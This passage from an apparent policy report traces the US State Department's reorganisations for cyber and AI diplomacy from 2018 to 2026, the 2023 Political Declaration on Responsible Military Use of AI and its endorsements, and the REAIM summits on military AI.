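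GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2020) found that the State Department had planned the bureau without involving the other federal agencies that work on international cyber issues, which increased the risk of duplicated effort. The department rejected the recommendation to consult them, saying it was not aware of those agencies having consulted it before reorganising their own cyber offices.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the bureau anyway on 7 January 2021, 13 days before the administration left office. Four members of Congress (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) criticised the timing, according to MeriTalk's *State Must Provide Sufficient Evidence for CSET, GAO Says*. Three weeks later GAO reported that the bureau still did not exist and that the department had not justified it with evidence. When GAO asked for its analysis, the department supplied the 2018 slides and a memo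 to the Secretary. According to the slides, dividing the work could make it harder to coordinate and to reach a common position. In the memo, the department did not explain how to avoid this, and it proposed merging different offices from those in the plan sent to Congress. It did not explain the budget or staffing figures in either document.

The department answered that the cyber coordinator had been reporting informally to the arms control under secretary since mid-2018 without trouble. GAO did not accept this as proof and said it had been unable to confirm the claim with other bureaus. GAO showed that the department had not made its case in writing, but not that arms control was the wrong place for the work. Engel's objection went further, and it arguably applies even more to AI than to cyber security, since companies build most AI for civilian customers.

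### The cyber bureau of 2022

The next secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed that the department needed a bureau but reviewed its mission and "placement", as Bugos reported in April 2021. In April 2022 the department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy under the Deputy Secretary of State, outside the arms control chain, which was much closer to what Congress had wanted. The bureau was responsible for national security, economic opportunities and "values considerations" together, according to the State Department's *Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* page. GAO judged this bureau more favorably than the earlier version, finding in 2024 that bringing the work together under an ambassador had better positioned the department to meet its cyber diplomacy goals.

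In early 2023 the U.S. State Department added a special envoy for critical and emerging technologies. The announcement, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reproduced, listed AI among the envoy's subjects, along with biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum technology. The envoy's office was meant to develop foreign policy on these technologies and coordinate the department's other bureaus.

The State Department's two witnesses at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing *US Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2023), held on 15 November, were Nathaniel Fick, the cyber ambassador, and Matthew Graviss, the department's chief data and AI officer. Neither came from the arms control bureau. Fick compared AI with nuclear weapons and thought AI would be harder to contain. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as saying that controlling access to software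 was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible" and that the United States should concentrate on "running faster". Fick and Ford served in different administrations and different parts of the department, but both doubted that governments could restrict software as they restrict nuclear material.

### AI work inside the arms control bureau

The 2019 plan would have absorbed the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, but the office stayed in the arms control bureau and kept working on AI. AI was one of many subjects it handled, according to *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*, part of a guide to US agencies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The office led the department's work on space security, missile defence cooperation and the polar regions. It also dealt with AI's implications for national security and the risk that cyber operations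 might upset nuclear stability. The guide links the office to the first REAIM summit, in February 2023, where the United States launched its political declaration on military AI.

Mallory Stewart, who led the bureau, told Arms Control Today how it approached subjects where it thought a treaty was out of reach. On anti-satellite weapons, the United States renounced one harmful practice, the testing of missiles that smash satellites into debris, and asked other governments to do the same. Some 155 countries supported a UN resolution on the subject, and 37 made national commitments. Stewart hoped that governments would write these commitments into domestic law, which could make a binding international agreement easier later. She denied that Washington opposed binding agreements as such.

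The AI declaration also began with voluntary commitments that any government, including a rival, could accept. But it covered the whole range of military uses instead of a single act, so it was much less certain that a binding agreement would follow.

### The advisory board's study

In October 2022 the State Department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to study how AI and related technologies affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification. The board finished its 68-page report in October 2023, and the department published it on 16 November.

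Diplomats at the autonomous weapons talks mostly asked how to restrain weapons that use AI, while the board had to consider how AI might change the control of other weapons. The board said AI tools could help the United States detect hostile nuclear weapons programmes early and deter them, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). For example, a program that searches years of satellite images and shipping records may find a suspicious building or purchase that analysts have missed. But the board also warned that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development".

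That warning gave arms control officials a reason to care about frontier AI. A general-purpose model that helps someone make a nerve agent threatens the Chemical Weapons Convention even if no army uses the model. The officials responsible for the convention could describe this danger to colleagues and foreign governments, but they had no authority over the companies that built such models. Other parts of government would have to deal with those companies.

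### The 2025 reorganisation

Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the department in July 2025 and expanded the arms control under secretary's portfolio from three bureaus to five. Thomas DiNanno, who took over the post, described the changes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2026. The arms control and nonproliferation bureaus merged, the military aid bureau stayed, and the portfolio gained a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. Two bureaus, one for terrorism and one for drugs and organised crime, moved in from elsewhere in the department. The five bureaus and three smaller offices had a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion, much of it foreign assistance.

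DiNanno argued that the merger was long overdue. He said the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus had often been "at odds with each other" although their subjects were "two sides of the same coin". Most of the early results he listed for the merged bureau involved nuclear energy agreements and keeping technology from adversaries. The bureau had completed talks on civil nuclear cooperation with five countries and sent more than 100 diplomatic protests to stop shipments for missile programmes. It had also helped to tighten visa checks, and refusals on grounds of technology security more than doubled in 2025, mainly among Chinese nationals. In describing the bureau, he mentioned AI as a possible way to verify the ban on biological weapons.

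He assigned the dangers of AI itself to the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Rubio had announced the bureau in 2025, but the department formally notified Congress and launched it only in March 2026, ABC News reported in *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. It has five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Officials told ABC that it would focus on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups.

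DiNanno told the senators that the bureau leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. He gave two examples, "promoting American AI security as the international gold standard" and penalizing adversaries that use AI maliciously. The bureau also covers quantum computing and undersea cables. In its best-known early operation, American officials inspected China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica, for the first time since 2012, to check whether it complied with the Antarctic Treaty.

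The 2025 arrangement is close to the plan that Congress blocked in 2019. Both put the security side of cyberspace, AI and outer space in one bureau under the arms control under secretary. But the cyber bureau created in 2022 has survived, and the two bureaus now share the subject. DiNanno said that Emerging Threats leads on cyber threats "alongside" the cyber bureau. At an April 2026 hearing on the nomination of a new cyber ambassador, a senator said that the reorganisation had also given the cyber bureau a larger science and technology mission, and that the ambassador would work with allies on technology standards and counter competitors such as China (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). An American proposal on the security of AI models could therefore reasonably start in either bureau, a problem the department had predicted in its slides in 2018.

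### From common norms to named adversaries

The reorganisation also changed the department's goals for AI. Under Stewart, the arms control bureau drafted rules that the United States would follow and invited every other government to follow them too. DiNanno said the Bureau of Emerging Threats identifies hostile governments and uses diplomatic pressure to stop them from misusing technology. In describing its work, he did not mention the autonomous weapons talks or the political declaration.

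The administration's main reason was that the old department had been too slow. DiNanno called it "sclerotic" and said it had failed to anticipate how adversaries might turn new technology against the United States. The war with Iran gave this argument some support. Pro-Iranian hackers became more active after the American and Israeli attacks began in February 2026, and US authorities were investigating a breach at Stryker, a medical technology company, according to ABC News.

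DiNanno also told the committee that arms control without verification and enforcement offers only "the illusion of security". In his view, New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, had limited American weapons while China, which was not a party, rapidly built up its arsenal. By this standard, a voluntary declaration on military AI would be worth very little, because it has no inspectors or penalties and rivals can refuse to endorse it.

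He overstated how little his predecessors had done. The department had been organising joint responses to cyberattacks since 2018, and the Office of Emerging Security Challenges had worked on both AI and space. The interest in adversaries was not new either, since Ford had wanted the 2019 bureau to oppose foreign proposals that harmed American interests. But Ford also thought that norms and punishment depended on each other. He argued that a government can be penalised for irresponsible behaviour only "once everyone understands what it means to be a responsible actor". The UN norms of 2015 provide at least a starting point for cyberspace, and the guiding principles that CCW parties adopted in 2019 do the same for autonomous weapons. Governments have no comparable agreement on what counts as malicious use of a general-purpose AI model, so Washington may find it hard to persuade others to help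 punish it.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, approved of having the new bureau report to the arms control under secretary. He took this to mean that Washington was treating AI, cyber operations and space as part of the same strategic question as nuclear and conventional forces, but he doubted that diplomats could keep up with the technology.

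### Arms control offices in other countries

China has kept a simpler arrangement. Stewart's counterpart at the arms control talks of 6 November 2023, the first of their kind in several years, was Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control. Arms Control Today asked Stewart about the talks mainly in connection with nuclear weapons, and she said the Chinese side had been unable to answer many American questions.

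In December 2021, more than a year before the American declaration, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on the military uses of AI to the CCW's review conference. It covered far more than autonomous weapons. The paper asked governments, especially those of major powers, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage, start wars or pursue hegemony. It also said that weapons should remain under human control and that developing countries should have a say in making the rules. These appeals were general, with no definition of a forbidden weapon and no means of verification, but the paper publicly committed China to discussing military AI as a subject for arms control.

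The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two REAIM summits, and in both countries the foreign and defence ministries shared the work. The table compares the offices most visibly involved in each subject. Other departments also contribute, and the division of responsibilities is not always formal.

| Country | Autonomous weapons | Military AI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control and the disarmament delegation in Geneva | Foreign ministry's arms control diplomats, who presented the 2021 paper | Science ministry, which sent a vice minister to the first AI safety summit in 2023; the foreign ministry is also active |
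| Netherlands | Foreign ministry, through its disarmament delegation in Geneva | Foreign and defence ministries, hosts of REAIM in 2023 | Mainly the economic affairs ministry, working through EU law |
| South Korea | Foreign ministry | Foreign and defence ministries, hosts of REAIM in 2024 | Science and ICT ministry, co-chair of the ministers' session at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit |

In all three countries, arms control diplomats most clearly led on autonomous weapons, an issue that had reached them through the CCW. Science or economy ministries were more prominent on frontier AI, probably because they already dealt with the companies and researchers.

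### Staff and technical knowledge

An arms control office can't employ a specialist for every technology it negotiates about, so it brings in experts from elsewhere. For the 2023 talks with China, Stewart took a delegation from several US agencies and asked Beijing to bring its best experts too. The advisory board also provided outside knowledge, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has long placed scientists on fellowships in federal agencies, including the State Department. Fellows usually stay for a year or two, so they bring current knowledge but may leave before a negotiation is over.

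There is little public evidence on whether these arrangements provide enough expertise. The most detailed staffing figure is still the 80 people planned in 2019 for a bureau that never opened and would have covered all of cyberspace security as well as eight technologies. GAO told a House subcommittee that the cyber bureau that did open still had difficulty ensuring that its staff had the relevant expertise. According to Computer Weekly, the department had not disclosed the Bureau of Emerging Threats' budget or staff size when the bureau began work.

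The department named three leaders for the new bureau, all from regional or public diplomacy. Anny Vu, the senior official in charge, had just run the US embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires, which is useful experience for a bureau concerned with China. JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* reports that Jan Piechowski had worked on public diplomacy in the Western Hemisphere and Mary Bischoping on Afghanistan and Pakistan. David Small, a board member of the security company Xcape, was sceptical about what diplomats could do in a technical emergency. "They'll handle the negotiations beautifully, but the system is still going to crash," he told Computer Weekly. He expected the bureau to concentrate at first on sanctions and treaties. His criticism is less serious because the department did not mean the bureau to repair networks, but even a sanctions office needs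 people who can judge technical evidence about who carried out an attack.

### Two officials' later careers

Ford left government in 2021 for research and teaching. He spent two years at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, and became founding director of its Center for Strategic Competition. He was also a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution until 2024. According to CSIS's *Christopher Ford*, he then combined a professorship at Missouri State University with foreign policy work at the think tank. Governments can still draw on a former official's experience of these negotiations through such work, though a research institute cannot instruct a delegation.

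From 2018 to 2021 DiNanno was a senior official in the arms control bureau, and his title included "emerging threats", according to ExecutiveGov. He then worked for the House intelligence committee and for a University of Nebraska institute that does research for the military, where he directed work on wargaming. He returned to the department in Donald Trump's second term as under secretary, in charge of a bureau named "emerging threats". Stewart had resigned by then. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed Christopher Yeaw as her successor by 53 votes to 43, according to Congress.wiki's *PN499-12*, and Yeaw took charge of the merged arms control and nonproliferation bureau.

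## The US political declaration on military AI, 2023 to 2026

The arms control bureau's most ambitious work on AI under Mallory Stewart was the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of rules that the bureau drafted with the Pentagon and then asked other governments to endorse. The declaration is two pages long and has no legal force. The United States launched it alone on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and issued a revised text that November with the endorsement of 45 other states. The work stopped after the change of administration in January 2025.

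### From Pentagon policy to an international text

Most of the declaration's content came from the Defense Department. The oldest source is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012. American delegates in Geneva defended its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". With some exceptions, the directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The purpose is to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks rarer and less harmful. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed an updated version in January 2023, a few weeks before the declaration appeared, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*.

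The directive covers only weapons. For other uses of AI, the drafters could draw on five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO followed with a very similar set in 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, describes the declaration as an international version of these texts.

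Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, an army legal adviser who did not, explain it clause by clause in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They stress that it applies to payroll, recruitment and intelligence software as well as weapons. They cite the directive's reviews as an example of the senior oversight that endorsing states should provide, and they trace the measure on bias to the "equitable" principle. The United States was therefore asking other states to accept rules that it had mostly already set for its own forces.

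### Twelve practices become ten measures

The February text had twelve "best practices", which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. The November text has ten measures, lettered A to J. It kept ten of the original practices in some form, dropped the one on nuclear weapons, and moved the one on further talks to a list of pledges at the end.

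| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles for their armed forces | A: armed forces adopt and implement "these principles"; a pledge on publicity moves to the end |
| Law | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews, so that forces use AI "only" in line with the law | B: "appropriate steps", without "only"; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
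| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in decisions on use | No equivalent |
| Senior officials | Oversee "all" AI with high-consequence applications | C: oversee it "effectively and appropriately", without "all" |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | D: "proactive steps" |
| Care | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E: "appropriate care" |
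| Records | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | F: also transparent, but only to "relevant defense personnel" |
| Training | Users understand a system's limits and can judge in context | G: adds the risk of automation bias |
| Purpose | Explicit, well-defined uses | H: no real change |
| Testing | Rigorous testing across the life cycle, plus monitoring of systems that keep learning | I: the same, but monitoring is one possible method |
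| Safeguards | Systems can detect unintended consequences, and people can shut them down | J: these abilities become examples of "appropriate safeguards" |
| Further talks | Include how to apply the practices to exports | Closing pledges, with no mention of exports |

Some of the changes strengthened the text. Michael Depp, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed the additions on transparency and automation bias. The closing pledges still include the promise to keep talking, which Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, thought had been removed. The opening paragraph also became broader. In February, the U.S. State Department had written that the use of AI in armed conflict must respect humanitarian law. The November version begins by requiring all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law, so it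 also covers peacetime use.

Other changes gave governments more freedom. Under the February version, endorsing states were to build AI systems that people could switch off, but the November version listed a shutdown function only as one example of a suitable safeguard. It also dropped the line on exports, so a government that sells AI to a foreign army no longer agrees to discuss how these rules should apply to the sale. Another omission was the phrase "human judgment", which the United States had spent years promoting. Officials gave no public reason, but many of the countries they were trying to win over preferred "human control", and leaving out both terms avoided an argument over which to use.

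The drafting shows how arms control officials write for a large and varied group of governments. Six of the ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend such qualifiers. They say testing should be "appropriate" because a failure in a weapon is worse than one in an accounting program. States should "minimize" bias because nobody can eliminate it, and only "unintended" bias because a ministry may want its promotion software to favour officers who speak foreign languages. The reasons are sensible, but each qualifier also lets a government judge its own conduct.

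The declaration's lettered measures describe what states "should" do, while its closing section lists what endorsing states "will" do, beginning with implementing the measures. Endorsing the text is therefore a promise, though a political one. Another clause makes the declaration "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere. As in the mandate for the autonomous weapons group, this phrase let governments with opposite aims accept the same text. Austria could endorse it while campaigning for a treaty, and the United States could do so while opposing one. The declaration deals similarly with the lack of an agreed definition of AI. It says the term has "a range of interpretations" and offers one that states could use for the purposes of the declaration.

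### The nuclear provision

Under the February text, states should keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 did not mention nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had used the same words in August 2022 in a paper for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

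The provision was missing in November. Depp, an outside analyst, attributes this to governments that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. His explanation is unofficial but plausible, since Austria and Ireland, which both endorsed the November text, belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But about 60 countries endorsed a REAIM document in September 2024 that contained almost the same sentence, so the objection was not shared by everyone or was not final.

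The omission probably made little practical difference. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France had endorsed the declaration by March 2024, and they had already made this promise together. Depp wanted the United States to pursue the matter with China and Russia instead, through the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the Security Council. American officials kept raising it. In May 2024 Paul Dean, Stewart's deputy, told journalists that "we would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI" and invited China and Russia to say the same, according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement on human control that November. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, in its report to the next Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference.

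### Why the bureau chose voluntary commitments

By 2023 the United States had opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons for years. In 2021 it had suggested a non-binding code of conduct to the experts' group in Geneva, but the idea made little progress. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association thought the declaration grew out of the dispute there between Washington and the many governments that wanted a binding ban. A declaration gave American diplomats a proposal of their own to promote. It also let them avoid the group's consensus rule, under which Russia could have blocked any line it disliked.

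Stewart denied that the aim was to prevent a treaty. She told Arms Control Today that the two approaches were "consistent", and noted that the United States had voted for Austria's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Asked whether there was a place for a binding agreement, she answered "Eventually, yes", provided that governments could first agree on its contents. Her doubts about defining AI were a reason to delay a treaty on AI, but a weaker reason to delay one on autonomous weapons.

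The choice makes more sense for the broad subject of military AI. Dean called the ten measures "meta rules", meaning rules for developing and using any AI application. None of them prohibits a weapon or a practice. It is hard to imagine a treaty governing missile guidance and payroll software in the same terms, but a ministry can reasonably promise to define, test and supervise both. An American fact sheet quoted by Steene and Jenks also presented the declaration as preserving states' right to self-defence and their ability to develop military AI. Governments that planned to use a lot of military AI could therefore endorse the text without giving anything up.

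### Who endorsed it

No other government publicly endorsed the declaration for more than eight months. The first group did so on 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London. Depp counts 31 original signatories, while Steene and Jenks count 32, probably because they include the United States. On 13 November the U.S. State Department (2023) named 45 states that had joined the United States, for a total of 46. By 22 November the total had reached 47, Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* for the Pentagon's news service.

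Fifty-four states, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration by their first meeting in March 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Stewart gave the same figure in April, as did Dean in May. Other governments could still join, so this may not be the final count.

Dean emphasised that the 54 states came from every UN regional group, but more than half were European. The 45 partners named in November included four African states and none from Latin America. The Dominican Republic, Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine joined later. China, Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea were absent. Norway, a NATO ally, was also absent, as was the Philippines, where Depp expected the United States to want to base autonomous systems. He warned that Washington would be "simply writing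 down an existing norm" if it talked only to governments that already agreed with it.

### The March 2024 plenary and its working groups

The State Department hosted the plenary outside Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. The 161 participants came from 60 countries, of which 46 had endorsed the declaration and 14 were observers. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that Stewart opened the meeting and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, closed it. Mortelmans said it was important to both departments that the declaration "is not just a piece of paper".

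Governments met in private, without the campaigners and companies that attend the REAIM summits. Stewart thought officials would speak more openly about their difficulties that way. Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. Matthew Kuan Johnson, from its AI office, took delegates through the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials who have to apply the department's principles. Mortelmans said others had knowledge to contribute too, citing Ukraine's wartime experience with AI.

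The participants set up three working groups to prepare for another plenary in 2025. The groups divided the declaration's measures B to J, three each, while measure A, on adopting the principles, applied to all three groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which means producing evidence that a system is reliable enough to trust. It covered the three most technical measures, on defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, auditable records and appropriate care. Austria chaired the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and bias.

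Austria took part in the American process even while it was leading the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats evidently saw some use in the process, and their participation supports Stewart's argument that a government could pursue both.

### What the testing measure asks of a defence ministry

Measure I calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of a system's safety, security and effectiveness, for its defined uses and throughout its life. Suppose an endorsing ministry buys software to pick out armoured vehicles in drone video. Under measure H it would first have to define how the software will be used, including the types of vehicle, the cameras, the terrain and what soldiers may do with the results. It could then decide how many armoured vehicles the software may miss and how often it may mistake a bus for one. It would also have to find out whether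 an enemy could fool the software or tamper with it.

The tests should match those conditions, and they should be stricter if the army will use the results to choose targets. They must continue after the software enters service, because the supplier may update it, or commanders may send it from a desert to a city, where vehicles look different and civilians are close by. Stewart and Dean both singled out this kind of change as a danger. If the software keeps learning in the field, the ministry also has to check that its critical safety features still work. For example, an update that makes it better at finding tanks should not make it worse at recognising ambulances. Measure F requires records that the ministry's own auditors can examine.

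Other governments would have trouble finding out whether any of this had happened. The declaration sets no pass marks or timetable and provides no reporting form or inspectors. Endorsing states promise only to "release appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. Steene and Jenks say that the measure on auditing does not give outsiders a right to inspect. A ministry also has good reason to keep test results secret, since they would show an enemy how to defeat the system.

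Outsiders can check whether a ministry has rules and people to apply them. Britain, one of the endorsing states, publishes some of this information. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes what the ministry's senior officers for responsible AI do and what progress they have made since 2024. A foreign government can learn from such a report that somebody is in charge of testing, but not whether a particular targeting program passed. An accident would not show whether the program had been properly tested either, because well-tested systems sometimes fail and badly tested ones may work for years.

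### Critics and officials

The Arms Control Association responded on the day of the launch with *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). In it, senior fellow Michael Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable", but said that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". Daryl Kimball, the association's director, wanted Washington to support negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva instead. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons, was harsher in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), which ranked the commitments "among the weakest" that any government had put forward in the UN talks.

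Dean answered that common standards have to come first. He said that countries were only beginning to bring AI into their armed forces, and that this was a rare chance to shape their behaviour early. He argued that following the ten measures would do much to control the risks. The meetings were meant to help countries that lacked the expertise. A small defence ministry might indeed gain expertise from a working group on testing, and a treaty alone would not give it the skills to test software.

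Klare was right about enforcement, as the testing measure shows. The declaration sets no penalty for a government that ignores it, so Dean went too far when he told journalists that it would "ensure there is no accountability gap". A treaty would give other governments a legal basis for complaint and make the commitment harder to abandon, though it would still be difficult to inspect another army's software. The officials' case for doing without a treaty depended on sustained practical work among the endorsing states, which needed continued American support.

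### After January 2025

That support ended with the Biden administration. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written in February 2026, says that the process held one plenary and created the working groups, then "stopped" when the administration changed. Just Security's later article, *AI in the Military Domain*, says that the United States "suspended its efforts". Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* also describes the declaration's help to other armed forces in the past tense. None of these analysts reports that Washington formally withdrew its endorsement. The declaration therefore appears to have been left idle, although the evidence comes mainly from outside observers.

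American officials' statements and actions since then are consistent with that. Thomas DiNanno did not mention the declaration when he described the State Department's AI work to senators in March 2026. In late 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one the year before, and objected to "a global governance regime" for the technology. A government could oppose a UN process and still keep its own declaration, but an administration with these views had little reason to organise another plenary.

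Some of the American policy behind the declaration has also changed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This rejected the principle that the drafters had used for measure D, on bias. He redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems that the department uses securely and within the law. The department's January 2026 AI strategy permits "any lawful use" and, as Just Security notes, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle.

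Testing has fared better. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies. This requirement is close to measure I, and is stronger for American agencies because it is a presidential order. It does not help the other endorsing states, which were supposed to learn from one another how to meet the same standard.

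Those states' own commitments still stand. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) says the UN Secretary-General listed the declaration among existing initiatives in his June 2025 report on military AI. But the declaration has no secretariat, budget or fixed schedule of meetings, so the practical work depended on a host. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits, which middle powers run, could take over some of that work.

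## The REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026

On 15 and 16 February 2023 the Netherlands, in partnership with South Korea, brought officials, military officers, companies and researchers to The Hague for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States launched its declaration. South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. About 60 governments endorsed the non-binding text from Seoul, but Spain's list of endorsements for the A Coruña text has only 45 names.

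### Why the summits began outside the UN

By 2023 diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for almost nine years, but the CCW's mandate did not cover other military uses of AI. According to Just Security, the Netherlands wanted to discuss military AI more broadly, involve people from outside government and get states moving again on common standards. A summit let the host set the agenda and the guest list without first getting every CCW party to agree on a mandate. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) credits the Dutch and South Korean governments with extending the international discussion to the full range of military uses within two years.

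The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia could not obstruct a REAIM text, but it also had no reason to respect the result. Just Security reports that Russian delegates at UN talks in June 2026 called the process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. HCSS records a milder form of the same complaint, that REAIM is less inclusive and has less formal legitimacy than a universal forum.

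The American and NATO origins of the phrase "responsible AI" were another obstacle for the summits. Vestner and François-Blouin, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, thought the first summit had introduced the idea to a wider group of states, but they were unsure whether China, or governments such as Austria's that wanted to ban autonomous weapons, would engage with it. China endorsed the first summit document but neither of the later ones, and Austria endorsed the most recent.

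Foreign and defence ministries ran the summits together, so arms control diplomats worked alongside the people who buy and use military AI. The defence side was prominent at the summit in Spain. Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026) describes a panel of army, navy and air force officers, moderated by the general who runs the defence ministry's information systems. The foreign ministry's director general for foreign and security policy led the closing ceremony because bad weather kept his minister away. The magazine belongs to the defence ministry and may give defence officials extra coverage, but disarmament ambassadors did not dominate the meeting as they do in Geneva.

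### Companies and researchers in the room

Campaigners and academics can observe the autonomous weapons talks, but REAIM made outsiders full participants. More than 2,000 experts from over 90 countries came to Seoul, according to Just Security. Over 1,000 people came to A Coruña, where companies gave live demonstrations in an exhibition area. Navantia, Spain's state-owned shipbuilder, showed a digital system for ships that it had developed with the University of Vigo.

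Software engineers and weapons buyers can tell diplomats which rules an army could actually carry out. The day before the A Coruña summit, HCSS and a Canadian research centre ran a workshop on a management chart called a RACI matrix (HCSS, *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit*, 2026). For each stage in a system's life, the chart shows who does the work, who is accountable for it, who must be consulted and who must be informed. If a contractor retrained a targeting program after an army had started using it, a completed chart would show whether the contractor, the procurement office or the commander had to approve the new version. The CCW's guiding principles require accountability but don't specify who must approve such a change.

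Companies also have products to sell, and *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that their advice can turn into undue influence over rules and standards. Governments insist that they alone make the decisions, but a ministry that relies on suppliers to explain the technology may lose its independent judgement even if it keeps formal control.

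According to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), the opening panel in A Coruña recommended a much shorter procurement process, and speakers at several sessions promoted "AI solutions" without explaining what problem they would solve. The article objects that armed forces need time during procurement to check whether a system is safe and fit for service. The summit's document is also cautious on this point and recommends writing testing requirements into procurement policy.

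### The Hague and Seoul documents

The 2023 Call to Action was mostly an appeal, which a government could endorse without deciding what its own armed forces should change. *Background*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises it as urging governments and others to prioritise developing, deploying and using military AI responsibly. An account on the website WebJosh mentions nearly two dozen points, including one on how to collect, share and archive the data that AI systems use.

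South Korea held the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September 2024 with Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya as co-hosts. Organisers first held regional consultations, which gave governments outside Europe and East Asia an earlier say. Ninety-six countries sent representatives, and the resulting Blueprint for Action had more practical guidelines than the Hague text, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024). Governments endorsing the Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, encouraged legal reviews, training, better cyber security, "clear accountability frameworks", confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practice.

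The Blueprint included the commitment to human control over nuclear weapons that the United States had dropped from its own declaration. China did not endorse the Blueprint, and Northeast Herald's *REAIM summit* presented this as a refusal to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. That reading is doubtful, because Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly made a similar commitment two months later. China may have objected to other parts of the text, or to endorsing it in that forum.

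### What Pathways to Action recommends

Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Summit 2026* that Spain wanted the third summit, on 4 and 5 February 2026, to take "concrete, practical, and realistic steps". REAIM (2026) published 21 recommendations. Nine cover what governments should do at home, and the rest cover law and general practice, international cooperation, and relations with industry and researchers.

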